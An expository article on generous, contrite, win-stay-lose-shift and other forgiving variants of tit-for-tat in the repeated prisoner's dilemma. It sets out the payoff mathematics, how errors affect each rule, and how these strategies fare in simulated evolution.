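# Generous and adaptive versions of tit-for-tat, and whether they help or hurt cooperation in simulated evolution

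## The repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat and how simulations make strategies evolve

Tit-for-tat is a rule for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game that biologists, economists and computer scientists use to study how cooperation can arise among self-interested players. A player using the rule cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. Since the early 1990s, researchers have proposed many variants. Generous versions sometimes cooperate after the opponent defects, and adaptive versions keep a running estimate of how cooperative the opponent has been and use it to choose each move.

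One of these variants may do well against a single opponent but leave everyone vulnerable to defectors once many players adopt it. Researchers therefore test the variants in simulated populations where successful strategies spread. In some simulations, forgiving reciprocators sustain cooperation for very long periods, while in others they make it easier for defection to return. Much of the difference comes from details of the game and of the simulated evolution.

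### The game

In a single prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R. If both defect, each gets the punishment payoff P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting then gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, because T > R and P > S, but if both defect, each gets P instead of R. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

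The donation game is the simplest version, and most of the simulations use it. A player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b, where b is greater than c. Defecting changes neither player's payoff. So T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. In the running example, b = 3 and c = 1, so those payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1.

A selfish player has no reason to cooperate if the game is played once, but may have one if it is repeated, because the other player can respond. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) assumes that another round follows each round with probability δ, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). Against a tit-for-tat player, someone who always defects collects b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Someone who always cooperates collects b − c in every round, for an expected total of (b − c)/(1 − δ). Always cooperating therefore earns more than always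 defecting when δ exceeds c/b. In the running example, δ needs to exceed only one third, which corresponds to an expected length of one and a half rounds.

That makes cooperation possible but not certain. Two players who always defect are also each giving the best reply to the other, and the folk theorems of game theory show that a long enough game has a vast number of such equilibria. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, point out that equilibrium analysis alone cannot determine which one a population will reach. Predicting that requires a model of how strategies change.

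### Reactive strategies and what they earn

The number of possible strategies is enormous, since a player could take the whole history of the game into account. Much of the work on tit-for-tat considers only reactive strategies, which respond to just the other player's last move. Two numbers describe such a strategy: p, the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after the other player defected. Unconditional cooperation (ALLC) is (1, 1), unconditional defection (ALLD) is (0, 0), and tit-for-tat (TFT) is (1, 0). Generous tit-for-tat keeps p at 1 and raises q above zero, so q can be called the strategy's forgiveness. The difference r = p − q is its degree of reciprocity, the amount by which the other player's cooperation makes one's own more likely. TFT has r = 1, while ALLC and ALLD both have r = 0 because neither responds to the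 other player's moves.

When two reactive players meet for a very long game, and neither is perfectly deterministic, the opening move stops mattering and each player's average payoff per round settles at a fixed value. For player 1 against player 2 it is

[b(q₁r₂ + q₂) − c(q₂r₁ + q₁)] / (1 − r₁r₂)

The formula follows from x₁ and x₂, the fractions of rounds in which the two players cooperate. Player 1 gains b whenever player 2 cooperates and loses c whenever player 1 cooperates, so player 1's average payoff per round is bx₂ − cx₁. Player 2 cooperates with probability q₂ if player 1 has just defected and q₂ + r₂ if player 1 has just cooperated, so x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁. Likewise, x₁ = q₁ + r₁x₂. Solving these two equations gives x₂ = (q₂ + r₂q₁)/(1 − r₁r₂) and x₁ = (q₁ + r₁q₂)/(1 − r₁r₂), which are the two halves of the formula. The denominator accounts for the effect of each move on later rounds.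 When player 1 cooperates, player 2's probability of cooperating next rises by r₂, which in turn raises player 1's by r₁r₂, and so on. The closer both players are to pure reciprocity, the longer this effect lasts.

*Direct Reciprocity*, a textbook chapter, pairs a generous reciprocator with a more suspicious one. The generous player cooperates with probability 0.9 after its partner cooperates and 0.3 after its partner defects, while the suspicious player's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1. Both are equally responsive, since the difference between the two probabilities is r = 0.6 for each. The generous player cooperates in 9/16 of all rounds and the suspicious player in 7/16. If each act of cooperation gives the partner b = 3 and takes c = 1 from the cooperator, the generous player earns 0.75 per round and the suspicious player 1.25. The less forgiving of two equally responsive players earns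 more when they play each other, although both would earn more if both cooperated more.

Under this formula, if player 1 cooperates a little more often, they lose c and gain br₂ for each extra cooperation, because player 2 responds in proportion to r₂. Cooperating more therefore raises player 1's payoff exactly when the opponent's degree of reciprocity is above c/b. This is always the case against TFT and never the case against ALLD or ALLC. Wolfe and Plotkin find the same threshold at every stage of their analysis.

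### What errors do to tit-for-tat

Now suppose that players occasionally make the opposite of the move they intended, with the same small probability e whether they meant to cooperate or defect. Two TFT players begin in mutual cooperation, and then one defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, while the first goes back to cooperating because it has just seen the other cooperate. They then take turns defecting, each copying the other's last move, until another mistake occurs. That mistake is as likely to start mutual defection as to restore mutual cooperation. Mutual defection also lasts until a mistake breaks it. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half taking turns defecting, so each player cooperates in only half of all rounds.

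The payoff formula gives the same answer. With errors, TFT behaves like the strategy (1 − e, e), whose degree of reciprocity is 1 − 2e. Against a copy of itself, its rate of cooperation is q/(1 − r) = e/(2e), which is one half for any positive e. Errors therefore reduce the average payoff from b − c to (b − c)/2, and the size of e affects only how long this takes. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a pair makes a mistake about once in fifty rounds, so the problem would hardly show in a game of ten rounds.

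Baek, Yi and Jeong (2017), in *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat*, derive the payoffs for every pairing of ALLC, ALLD and TFT under such errors. With b = 3, c = 1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, their expressions give these averages per round:

| Player's strategy | Against ALLC | Against ALLD | Against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 1.98 | −0.96 | 1.95 |
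| ALLD | 2.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| TFT | 1.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

TFT loses almost nothing to defectors, but TFT players get into feuds with each other. In a population of TFT players, an unconditional cooperator (ALLC) earns 1.95 while the others earn 1.00, because it does not take part in feuds. But in a population of unconditional cooperators, a defector earns 2.96 while the others earn 1.98. The obvious way to reduce TFT's feuds is to make it more forgiving, but too much forgiveness would turn it into ALLC, which defectors can exploit.

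### From tournaments to evolution

TFT owes its fame to two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. For the first, game theorists from several disciplines submitted 14 programs, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. Every program played every other. Some entries were elaborate; one built a statistical model of its opponent during the game and chose its moves by Bayesian inference. TFT, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest program and got the highest average score. Axelrod then circulated the results and invited new entries. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) stresses that the 62 entrants to the second round could design their programs with the lessons of the first in mind. TFT won again. In 2025, researchers rebuilt the second tournament from its surviving Fortran code to check the result.

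TFT never outscores the partner it is playing, but it can win a tournament by cooperating with many partners, because the winner is the strategy with the highest average score against a particular list of opponents. That list stays the same however badly some of its members do. In evolution, strategies that do well become more common, so the others face them more often.

Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran both kinds of experiment with a genetic algorithm, a search method that breeds new candidates from the more successful old ones. Each of twenty individuals carried a string of 70 instructions that fixed its move for every possible history of the last three rounds. In the first experiment, the individuals played eight programs from the second tournament, which Axelrod chose because scores against them predicted scores against the whole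 field. Over forty runs of 50 generations, most populations evolved rules much like TFT. But in eleven runs the typical rule did substantially better than TFT. It defected on the first move, then used the reply to identify and exploit one of the eight programs.

Axelrod did not regard these rules as better in general. If the opponents' numbers could also change, the exploited program would become rarer, and the exploiters would be "destroying the basis of their own success". In a second experiment the twenty individuals played one another, so the population was its own environment. Cooperation first collapsed, because few players responded to it and defection was the best reply to those who didn't. After ten or twenty generations some individuals began to reciprocate, did well with each other without losing much to defectors, and spread. Ten runs with twenty individuals are weak evidence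 about how long such cooperation lasts, but they are enough to show that it can develop in a way a tournament cannot reveal.

### Replicator dynamics

Later work mostly uses simpler models of evolution than the genetic algorithm. The first of the two main methods, replicator dynamics, treats the population as infinitely large and follows only the share of each strategy. At every moment one computes what each strategy earns on average against the current mix, and then the average for the population as a whole. A strategy's share grows or shrinks in proportion to the gap:

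rate of change of a share = share × (the strategy's payoff − the population's average payoff)

In a population with 10 per cent ALLC, 60 per cent ALLD and 30 per cent TFT, the payoffs in the table above give ALLC players an average of 0.21, ALLD players 0.32 and TFT players 0.51. The population average is 0.37, so TFT expands and the other two shrink. After each small change in the shares, the simulation recalculates the average payoffs. As TFT becomes common and defectors become scarce, ALLC starts to earn more than TFT and grows, and as ALLC grows, ALLD recovers.

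Baek, Yi and Jeong show that the shares can cycle indefinitely around a mixture in which ALLC and ALLD are equally common. In the running example, that mixture is close to a third of each strategy. They then add mutation, where a small fraction of offspring switch to another strategy at random. Even a little mutation makes the cycles die down, and the population settles near the mixture. The outcome still depends on the cost of cooperation. With c/b at 0.8, both of the starting points they illustrate lead there, but with c/b at 0.9, one of the two leads to a population of almost entirely defectors.

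The method is deterministic, so the same starting shares always produce the same history. Without mutation, a strategy that is absent at the start stays absent.

### Copying and mutation in a finite population

The second method follows a limited number of individuals and lets chance in. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, uses a typical version, which repeats the following steps:

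1. Each individual picks a random partner and the two play the repeated game. Everyone adds up the payoffs from all the games they took part in.
2. With a small probability μ, the mutation rate, an individual drops its strategy and takes a random new one.
3. Otherwise it looks at another individual, chosen at random, and decides whether to copy that role model's strategy. The probability of copying is 1/(1 + exp[−β(role model's payoff − own payoff)/2]).
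4. All individuals update together, and the next generation begins.

The parameter β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0, payoffs have no effect, and an individual copies a role model with a probability of 50 per cent. At β = 10, a common setting in Nowak's simulations, an individual copies a role model who earned 0.5 more with a probability of 92 per cent, and one who earned 0.5 less with a probability of 8 per cent. Individuals therefore sometimes make mistakes in copying, and a worse strategy can spread for a while by luck.

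Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, use an older alternative, the Moran process. At each step, one randomly chosen individual dies and the offspring of another replaces it. Individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to be the parent. The paper also assumes that mutations are so rare that each new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one arrives. This greatly simplifies the calculation, because nearly all the time everyone in the population uses the same strategy, and only the probabilities of switching from one shared strategy to another are needed. The assumption also excludes any situation in which many strategies coexist. Nowak's larger simulations, by contrast, have a thousand individuals and a mutation rate of 1 per cent, or about ten new mutants per generation.

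A mutant strategy's fixation probability is the chance that it spreads from a single individual to the whole population. In a population of N individuals where payoffs make no difference, this probability is 1/N, because each individual is equally likely to be the ancestor of the eventual population. Selection therefore favours a mutant if its fixation probability is above 1/N. Baek, Jeong and colleagues calculate that one TFT player among 99 defectors takes over with probability 0.013, compared with 1/N = 0.01.

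Neutral drift is random change in the shares of strategies that earn the same payoff. In a population of TFT players who never make errors, an ALLC mutant earns b − c, the same as everyone else, so the number of ALLC players rises and falls by chance. Selection does not counter this drift until a defector appears. In Nowak's simulations, which do include errors, cooperation usually ends through a related drift in which the reciprocators gradually become too lenient.

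A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once the whole population has adopted it, a few mutants playing any other strategy do worse than the residents. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced this definition in the early 1970s. The standard example is ALLD in the one-round donation game, where a lone cooperator loses c and gets nothing back. Error-free TFT is not evolutionarily stable, because ALLC mutants do just as well as the residents.

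This definition assumes an infinite population, and finite populations can behave differently. With the payoffs in the table, replicator dynamics eliminate TFT from a population of defectors if its initial share is below about 1 per cent, because TFT players that rare almost never meet each other, and they gain only when they do. In a population of a hundred, however, a single TFT player makes up 1 per cent, and one chance event can add a second. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues showed in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004) that selection can favour a lone TFT-like cooperator among defectors for this reason, and they proposed a separate definition of stability for finite populations.

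## Forgiving versions of tit-for-tat and how they fare against defectors and cooperators

Two TFT players who occasionally make mistakes lose half of what they could earn together, however rare the mistakes are. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that limited unconditional generosity recovers this loss without exposing the generous player to exploitation. A player can also end a cycle of retaliation by waiting for a second defection before retaliating, keeping track of who defected first, or taking their own last move into account as well as the opponent's. These rules differ in what they forgive, so they are vulnerable to different opponents.

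### How each rule handles a mistake

A generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) player forgives each defection with probability q and otherwise retaliates. If one of two GTFT players defects by accident, the other either forgives or retaliates. Each retaliation gives the opposing player the same choice, until one of them forgives. On average they retaliate (1 − q)/q times in total, which is nine times for q = 0.1, twice for q = 1/3 and once for q = 1/2.

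Tit-for-two-tats has no random element. A player using it defects only if the opponent has defected twice in a row, so a single mistake gets no response. It isn't a reactive strategy in the sense used so far, because the player has to remember two rounds.

Contrite tit-for-tat, which Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, separates justified from unjustified defection. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes it using each player's "standing". A player who cooperates is in good standing, and one who defects is in bad standing unless they were in good standing the round before and their opponent was not. A contrite player defects only when they are in good standing and their opponent is in bad standing. After defecting by accident, they accept one round of retaliation without hitting back.

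Firm-but-fair players defect only if, in the previous round, they cooperated and the opponent defected. They retaliate once and then cooperate again, even if the opponent is still defecting, whereas a TFT player would keep defecting until the opponent cooperated. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, study almost the same rule as a two-state automaton they call Forgiver. It stays in its cooperative state until the opponent defects, then moves to its defecting state for one round and returns to the cooperative state whatever the opponent does. Unlike a firm-but-fair player, a Forgiver player does not notice their own mistakes.

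The main rival to all these rules is win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), also called Pavlov. A WSLS player repeats its last move after a higher payoff (T or R) and changes it after a lower one (P or S), so it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round.

The table shows six rounds between two players who use the same rule, one of whom defects by mistake in round 2. In the GTFT example, the wronged player retaliates and the other then forgives.

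| Rule | Player who made the mistake | Other player |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | C D C D C D | C C D C D C |
| GTFT | C D C C C C | C C D C C C |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C D C C C C | C C C C C C |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | C D C C C C | C C D C C C |
| Firm-but-fair | C D C D C D | C C D C D C |
| WSLS | C D D C C C | C C D C C C |

Firm-but-fair surprisingly does no better than TFT here, even though it retaliates only once. Each retaliation exploits a player who has just cooperated, and that player then retaliates in turn. The rule helps only when the next mistake occurs, because the pair then returns to mutual cooperation whichever player makes it. Two TFT players are as likely to fall into mutual defection as to return to cooperation. In the long run, firm-but-fair players therefore cooperate in three quarters of all rounds, compared with half for TFT.

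These results assume that the players move simultaneously. When Zagorsky and colleagues let them take turns instead, the ranking changes. If the player who moves first in each round makes the mistake, one Forgiver player plays C D D C C C and the other plays C D C C C C, so they are cooperating again two rounds later. Two WSLS players get stuck in a three-round cycle in which both sometimes defect. For games of 100 rounds with b = 3, c = 1 and a 5 per cent error rate, Zagorsky and colleagues calculate that two Forgiver players earn 174.8 each, two WSLS players 106.5 and two TFT players 104.5. Without errors, two cooperating players would earn 200 each.

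The kind of mistake also matters. The mistakes discussed so far are wrong moves that both players see. If a contrite player instead misreads the opponent's cooperation as a defection, it retaliates, believing this is justified. The opponent sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates for the same reason, and the two keep taking turns defecting, as TFT players would. Boerlijst and colleagues show that WSLS players recover from such misunderstandings just as they recover from wrong moves. GTFT players also recover, because they sometimes forgive what they perceive as a defection. Contrite tit-for-tat also has the drawback that no fixed number of remembered moves is always enough to apply it. When two players take turns defecting, only the one who started is in bad standing, and that first defection may have happened arbitrarily long ago.

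### What the rules earn

The next table gives average payoffs per round in a very long game with b = 3, c = 1 and extremely rare mistakes. Players move simultaneously except in the row for Forgiver.

| Rule | Against ALLD | ALLD's payoff against it | Against ALLC | Against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| GTFT with q = 1/3 | −0.33 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
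| Contrite tit-for-tat | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Firm-but-fair | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Forgiver, taking turns | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| WSLS | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

GTFT players keep cooperating with defectors throughout the game, because they forgive a fixed share of defections no matter how many there have been. Firm-but-fair, Forgiver and WSLS players cooperate even more, in every second round against a defector. Tit-for-two-tats and contrite players stop after the opening rounds. In a game with an expected length of ten rounds, a TFT or contrite player loses a total of 1 against a defector, a tit-for-two-tats player loses 1.9, a GTFT player with q = 1/3 loses about 4, and a WSLS player loses about 5.3.

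The table leaves out the opponent that best exploits tit-for-two-tats, which otherwise looks ideal on these numbers. A player who defects in every second round never defects twice in a row, so the tit-for-two-tats player never retaliates. The exploiter gains b in every round and loses c in only half of them, for an average of b − c/2, or 2.5 per round, compared with 2 from mutual cooperation. The victim averages only 0.5. A population of tit-for-two-tats players can therefore resist ALLD but still be invaded by players who defect every other round.

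Even so, tit-for-two-tats can replace TFT when certain other strategies are present. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) recounts a 1987 argument by Boyd and Lorberbaum about games without errors. TFT and tit-for-two-tats players always cooperate with each other, so neither has an advantage. But suppose the population also contains a few "suspicious" players, who defect in the first round and play TFT afterwards. A tit-for-two-tats player overlooks the opening defection, and both then cooperate. A TFT player retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting. Tit-for-two-tats therefore earns more and spreads.

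None of the TFT variants exploits unconditional cooperators (ALLC), so in a population of GTFT players who never make mistakes, an ALLC player earns exactly as much as everyone else. Mistakes give ALLC an advantage over TFT players, but forgiveness removes nearly all of it. At an error rate of 1 per cent and q = 1/3, an ALLC player among GTFT players earns 1.96 per round and the GTFT players earn 1.94, compared with 1.95 and 1.00 in a population of TFT players.

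WSLS does reverse it. If a WSLS player defects by mistake against an ALLC player, it earns the temptation payoff and so keeps defecting until the next mistake. Over a long game, both players cooperate half the time, and the WSLS player exploits the cooperator the other half. An ALLC player in a WSLS population earns 0.5, while the residents earn 2. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund argued that WSLS has two main advantages over TFT. It corrects mistakes, and it exploits unconditional cooperators, who would otherwise spread and attract defectors.

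WSLS has its own weakness, which is that it retaliates for only one round. Someone who defects against a WSLS player gets T, then both defect and get P, and then the WSLS player cooperates again. Two rounds of mutual cooperation would have brought R twice. If another round follows with probability δ, Boerlijst and colleagues find that WSLS is evolutionarily stable only if T + δP is less than R + δR. In the donation game this means that δ must exceed c/(b − c), which is one half in the running example. If b is less than 2c, no value of δ is high enough. The same paper constructs a more cautious version, Prudent Pavlov, whose players go through two rounds of mutual defection before they cooperate again. A defector then gets cooperation only every third round, which makes exploitation less attractive.

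### How much forgiveness is too much

GTFT players can choose any q between 0 and 1, but above a certain value they make defection profitable. The ceiling follows from the threshold that Wolfe and Plotkin use: cooperating more pays only against an opponent whose degree of reciprocity r is above c/b. For a GTFT opponent r is 1 − q, so cooperating pays if

q < 1 − c/b

Comparing ALLD with a cooperator gives the same ceiling. Against a GTFT player, a defector receives b in a fraction q of rounds, an average of bq per round, while a cooperator averages b − c. Defecting is better only if bq is greater than b − c, so the ceiling on q is 1 − c/b, or two thirds in the running example. If the game may end after any round, the opponent gets to respond only with probability δ, and the ceiling falls to 1 − c/(δb), which is about 0.63 for an expected length of ten rounds.

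At exactly the ceiling, the cost of cooperating and the return on it cancel, so every opponent earns b − c against a GTFT player, whether they cooperate, defect or choose at random. Boerlijst and colleagues call rules with this property equalizers and show that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has many of them. An equalizer player gives the opponent no reason to either defect or cooperate. Some authors use the name GTFT only for the rule at this ceiling.

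In the general prisoner's dilemma, a GTFT player has to deter two kinds of opponent separately. Against ALLD, a GTFT player forgives in a fraction q of rounds, so the defector earns qT + (1 − q)P per round. This is no more than R if q is at most (R − P)/(T − P). An opponent who defects in every second round gets T when defecting, because the GTFT player is responding to cooperation. In the next round this opponent cooperates and gets R with probability q and S otherwise. The two rounds together bring no more than 2R if q is at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). The ceiling is the smaller of the two values:

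min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

This is Molander's optimal level of generosity, and Brembs gives it in the same form. In the donation game both expressions equal 1 − c/b, so both opponents set the same limit. With the payoffs of Axelrod's tournaments (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), they are one third and one half, so the ceiling is one third. The often-quoted advice to forgive one defection in three comes from these payoffs and is specific to them. Against a player who forgave 40 per cent of defections, ALLD would earn 2.6 per round, still less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, but an opponent who defected every second round would earn 3.1.

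### What forgiveness costs among defectors

A value of q below the ceiling protects a population that already consists of GTFT players. It doesn't explain how they could become common among defectors. Suppose a fraction x of the population plays GTFT and the rest plays ALLD, in a very long game with vanishingly rare mistakes. A GTFT player earns b − c from each other GTFT player and loses cq to each defector, for an average of x(b − c) − (1 − x)cq. A defector earns bq from each GTFT player and nothing from other defectors, for an average of xbq. The GTFT players do better, and spread, only if

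x > cq / [(b − c)(1 − q)]

A higher q raises this threshold because GTFT players lose more to defectors and defectors gain more from them. But a higher q also helps GTFT players end feuds. By the payoff formula for reactive strategies, two GTFT players with error rate e each defect in a fraction e/[q + 2e(1 − q)] of rounds. The table compares the harm and benefit for b = 3 and c = 1.

| Forgiveness q | Share of rounds in which two GTFT players each cooperate, at 1% errors | Share GTFT must exceed to spread among ALLD, with vanishing errors |
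|---|---|---|
| 0 (TFT) | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 6% |
| 1/3 | 97% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 98% | 50% |
| 2/3 (the ceiling) | 98.5% | 100% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first small amount of forgiveness. Raising q from 0 to 0.1 almost doubles the rate of cooperation, and GTFT then needs to make up only about 6 per cent of the population to get started. Raising q from one third to one half adds one percentage point of cooperation and doubles the share GTFT needs. A 1 per cent error rate raises these thresholds only slightly, to about 7, 27 and 52 per cent for the three middle rows.

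In this example, a q of around 0.1 is close to the best for invading defectors and then coping with occasional mistakes, but selection among the reciprocators favours a higher q. As long as everyone's q is below the ceiling, the residents' degree of reciprocity exceeds c/b, so a mutant who cooperates slightly more than they do earns slightly more. This advantage is tiny when errors are rare, but it persists until the population reaches the ceiling.

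The other rules have very different thresholds. WSLS needs a share above c/(b − c) to spread among defectors, which is 50 per cent here and the same as for GTFT with q = 1/2. Forgiver needs the same share when players take turns. When players move simultaneously, firm-but-fair can't spread with b = 3 and c = 1, because a defector surrounded by firm-but-fair players earns 1.5, as much as they earn from each other. Tit-for-two-tats and contrite players need only a tiny share in a long game. Boerlijst and colleagues rate contrite tit-for-tat as good as TFT at invading defectors, while GTFT and WSLS do poorly and need a "catalyser", another strategy that first makes the population more cooperative.

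TFT can help GTFT spread, and does so in some well-known simulations. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) supports this with a proof for a population of players close to ALLD, players close to TFT and generous players, under replicator dynamics. If the generous players' q is below a certain maximum, a region of starting mixtures leads to a population of only generous players. Without TFT's help, GTFT would at first have to spread by chance. In a population of a hundred, a single GTFT player with q = 1/3 would need about 25 others like it before selection stopped working against them.

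### Remembering more than one round

Tit-for-two-tats fails because its players overlook every isolated defection. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) examine how players who respond to the opponent's last n moves can forgive without making that mistake. They look for "partner" strategies, whose players are never the first to defect and give opponents no reason to defect. With one round of memory, the partners in the donation game are exactly the strategies (1, q) with q no greater than 1 − c/b.

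Glynatsi and colleagues prove that a short list of opponents is enough to test a strategy. If a player looks only at the opponent's last n moves, the opponent gains nothing by considering anything other than those moves, and can do as well as possible by repeating a fixed cycle of moves. For two rounds of memory, this leaves 16 opposing rules to check. In the donation game, it is enough to check ALLD and the rule that defects every second round.

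Each of them sets one limit. After a partner defects twice in a row, a player may cooperate with a probability of at most 1 − c/b, as before. After one cooperation and one defection, the limit is 1 − c/(2b), averaged over the two possible orders. With b = 3 and c = 1, the limits are two thirds and five sixths. Tit-for-two-tats players exceed the second limit by always cooperating after a single defection, and they are much stricter than necessary after two, when they never cooperate. A player who cooperated five times out of six after a single defection would be nearly as tolerant, and nobody could profit by defecting against them.

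With three rounds of memory there are 256 rules to check, and five of them matter: ALLD, the player who defects every second round, and players who endlessly repeat CCD, CDD or CCDD. The result becomes simpler for players who only count the opponent's defections and ignore their order. If k of the last n moves were defections, such a player can cooperate with probability at most

1 − (k/n)(c/b)

Each remembered defection lowers the limit by c/(nb). In the running example with three rounds of memory, the limits are 8/9 after one defection, 7/9 after two and 2/3 after three. Remembering more than n rounds doesn't help an opponent exploit these rules.

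If mistakes are vanishingly rare, nearly all of these strategies remain approximate equilibria, meaning that any gain from deviating is arbitrarily small. With a fixed positive error rate, Glynatsi and colleagues can guarantee cooperation in equilibrium only for certain equalizers. With one round of memory, the only such equalizer is GTFT at its generosity ceiling. Longer memories add variants that punish a defection after some delay. Whether any other strategies remain partners at a positive error rate is an open question.

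They also let strategies evolve in populations of 100 that began as unconditional defectors, with b = 1, c = 0.5 and rare mutations. In each of twenty runs per setting, they recorded the strategy that resisted the most mutants. These strategies behaved like partners, in that they almost always cooperated after full cooperation and their forgiveness stayed within the limits. Average cooperation was high only where partners were common. It increased with memory length, but much less for players who only counted defections.

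Under the equilibrium conditions, it doesn't matter whether a defection happened in the last round or the one before. But in the simulations, the successful strategies with two rounds of memory were more likely to punish a defection if it had just happened. Glynatsi and colleagues attribute this to the way their simulation generates mutants. It draws each probability at random, so it never produces a player who is certain to cooperate after full cooperation, only players who do so with a probability of, say, 0.99. Among such slightly unreliable cooperators, prompt punishment protects better against invaders.

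### Games with more than two choices

Real help often comes in degrees. In *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) extend the ceiling to games with any finite number of actions, again for players who respond only to the opponent's last move. The game must be additive, meaning that each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on their own action and another that depends on the opponent's. The donation game is additive because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the opponent's by b, whatever the opponent does.

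In these games it is enough to compare a strategy with opponents who always choose the same action. Lesigang and colleagues use this to find every strategy that is a best reply to itself, and sort these strategies by how two players using the same one act toward each other. The ordinary donation game has three groups of these strategies. In the first, which consists of the strategies (1, q) with q up to the ceiling, both players always cooperate. In the second, both always defect. The third consists of the equalizers, whose degree of reciprocity is exactly c/b, and both players mix cooperation and defection.

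The main example adds a moderate action that gives the opponent a smaller benefit at a smaller cost. Suppose full cooperation gives 3 and costs 1, while moderate help gives 2 and costs 0.5. Two players who always cooperate fully each earn 2 per round. To keep an opponent from defecting, a player must respond to defections with an average benefit of no more than 2, and any mix of actions within that limit works. The player can cooperate fully after two defections in three, as in the two-action game, or respond to every defection with moderate help, which gives exactly 2.

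The same conditions cover costly punishment if the third action harms the opponent instead of helping. A player who sometimes punishes defection can forgive it more often the rest of the time, because only the opponent's average payoff matters. But mutual punishment can never be an equilibrium. Punishing lowers a player's own payoff, so either player would do better by doing nothing, since the opponent's response could not be any worse than the punishment they already receive.

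Lesigang and colleagues then simulated evolution in the three-action game, varying the benefit of full cooperation from 2.2 to 4. When the benefit was low, the most common equilibria had everyone giving moderate help. As it rose, strategies that sustain full cooperation took over. The researchers also tested how well each kind of equilibrium resisted random mutants, and the equalizers that use all three actions did worst. Equalizers give every opponent the same payoff, so a mutant who meets them loses nothing by behaving differently.

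## The case that measured forgiveness helps cooperation

Strict reciprocators can establish themselves among defectors, but they lose much of what they gain to feuds. Forgiving reciprocators avoid the feuds but can rarely get started on their own. In the case for forgiveness, strict players first drive out the defectors, forgiving players then replace the strict ones, and the forgiving population keeps defectors out as long as it doesn't forgive too much. The idea comes from a computer experiment published in 1992, and later authors have proved parts of it.

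### A contest between a hundred strategies

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund described the experiment in *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992). They drew 99 reactive strategies at random, with every combination of p and q equally likely, and added (0.99, 0.01), which is TFT with an error rate of 1 per cent. Each strategy started with 1 per cent of the population, and the shares then changed by replicator dynamics. The games were infinitely long and used the payoffs of Axelrod's tournaments (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). There was no mutation, so no new strategy could enter.

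In Brembs's account, the strategies closest to ALLD grew rapidly at first, and most others nearly vanished. A defector gets 5 when its opponent cooperates and 1 otherwise, so against a random strategy it averages 3, as much as a player earns from constant mutual cooperation. An exact TFT player averages only about 2.2 against the same opponents. But once the defectors had eliminated the players they exploited, they mostly met each other and earned 1, while the few remaining near-TFT players still did well together. The near-TFT strategy took over, then lost ground to a more forgiving one. The final winner was the strategy closest to (1, 1/3), which always returns cooperation and forgives one defection in three.

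The payoffs of the three leading strategies explain this order. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derive formulas for them, which give these averages per round:

| Player's strategy | Against ALLD | Against near-TFT | Against GTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 1.00 | 1.04 | 2.33 |
| Near-TFT (0.99, 0.01) | 0.99 | 2.25 | 2.999 |
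| GTFT (1, 1/3) | 0.67 | 2.95 | 3.000 |

Near-TFT players lose almost nothing to defectors and earn a payoff of 2.25 from each other. In a population of only near-TFT players and defectors, near-TFT spreads once it exceeds 0.8 per cent of the population. GTFT would need a third of the population to spread among defectors. But among near-TFT players, a GTFT player earns 2.95 while the others earn 2.25, so GTFT can spread from any starting share. When GTFT is common, its players earn slightly more than near-TFT players and much more than defectors.

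The result depended heavily on the TFT players that Nowak and Sigmund had added by hand. In interviews for *Forgiveness Math*, an article in Discover magazine, they said that their first runs all went well for generous strategies. Nowak then discovered that his random number generator was biased and produced some strategies, including TFT, too often. With a correct generator, the runs consistently ended in ALLD, until the researchers found that adding about 1 per cent of TFT at the start reversed the outcome. In the successful runs, defectors dominated for about 100 generations, and GTFT was firmly established after about 300. Sigmund compared the strict players to a police force that cooperation needs at first and that later dies out.

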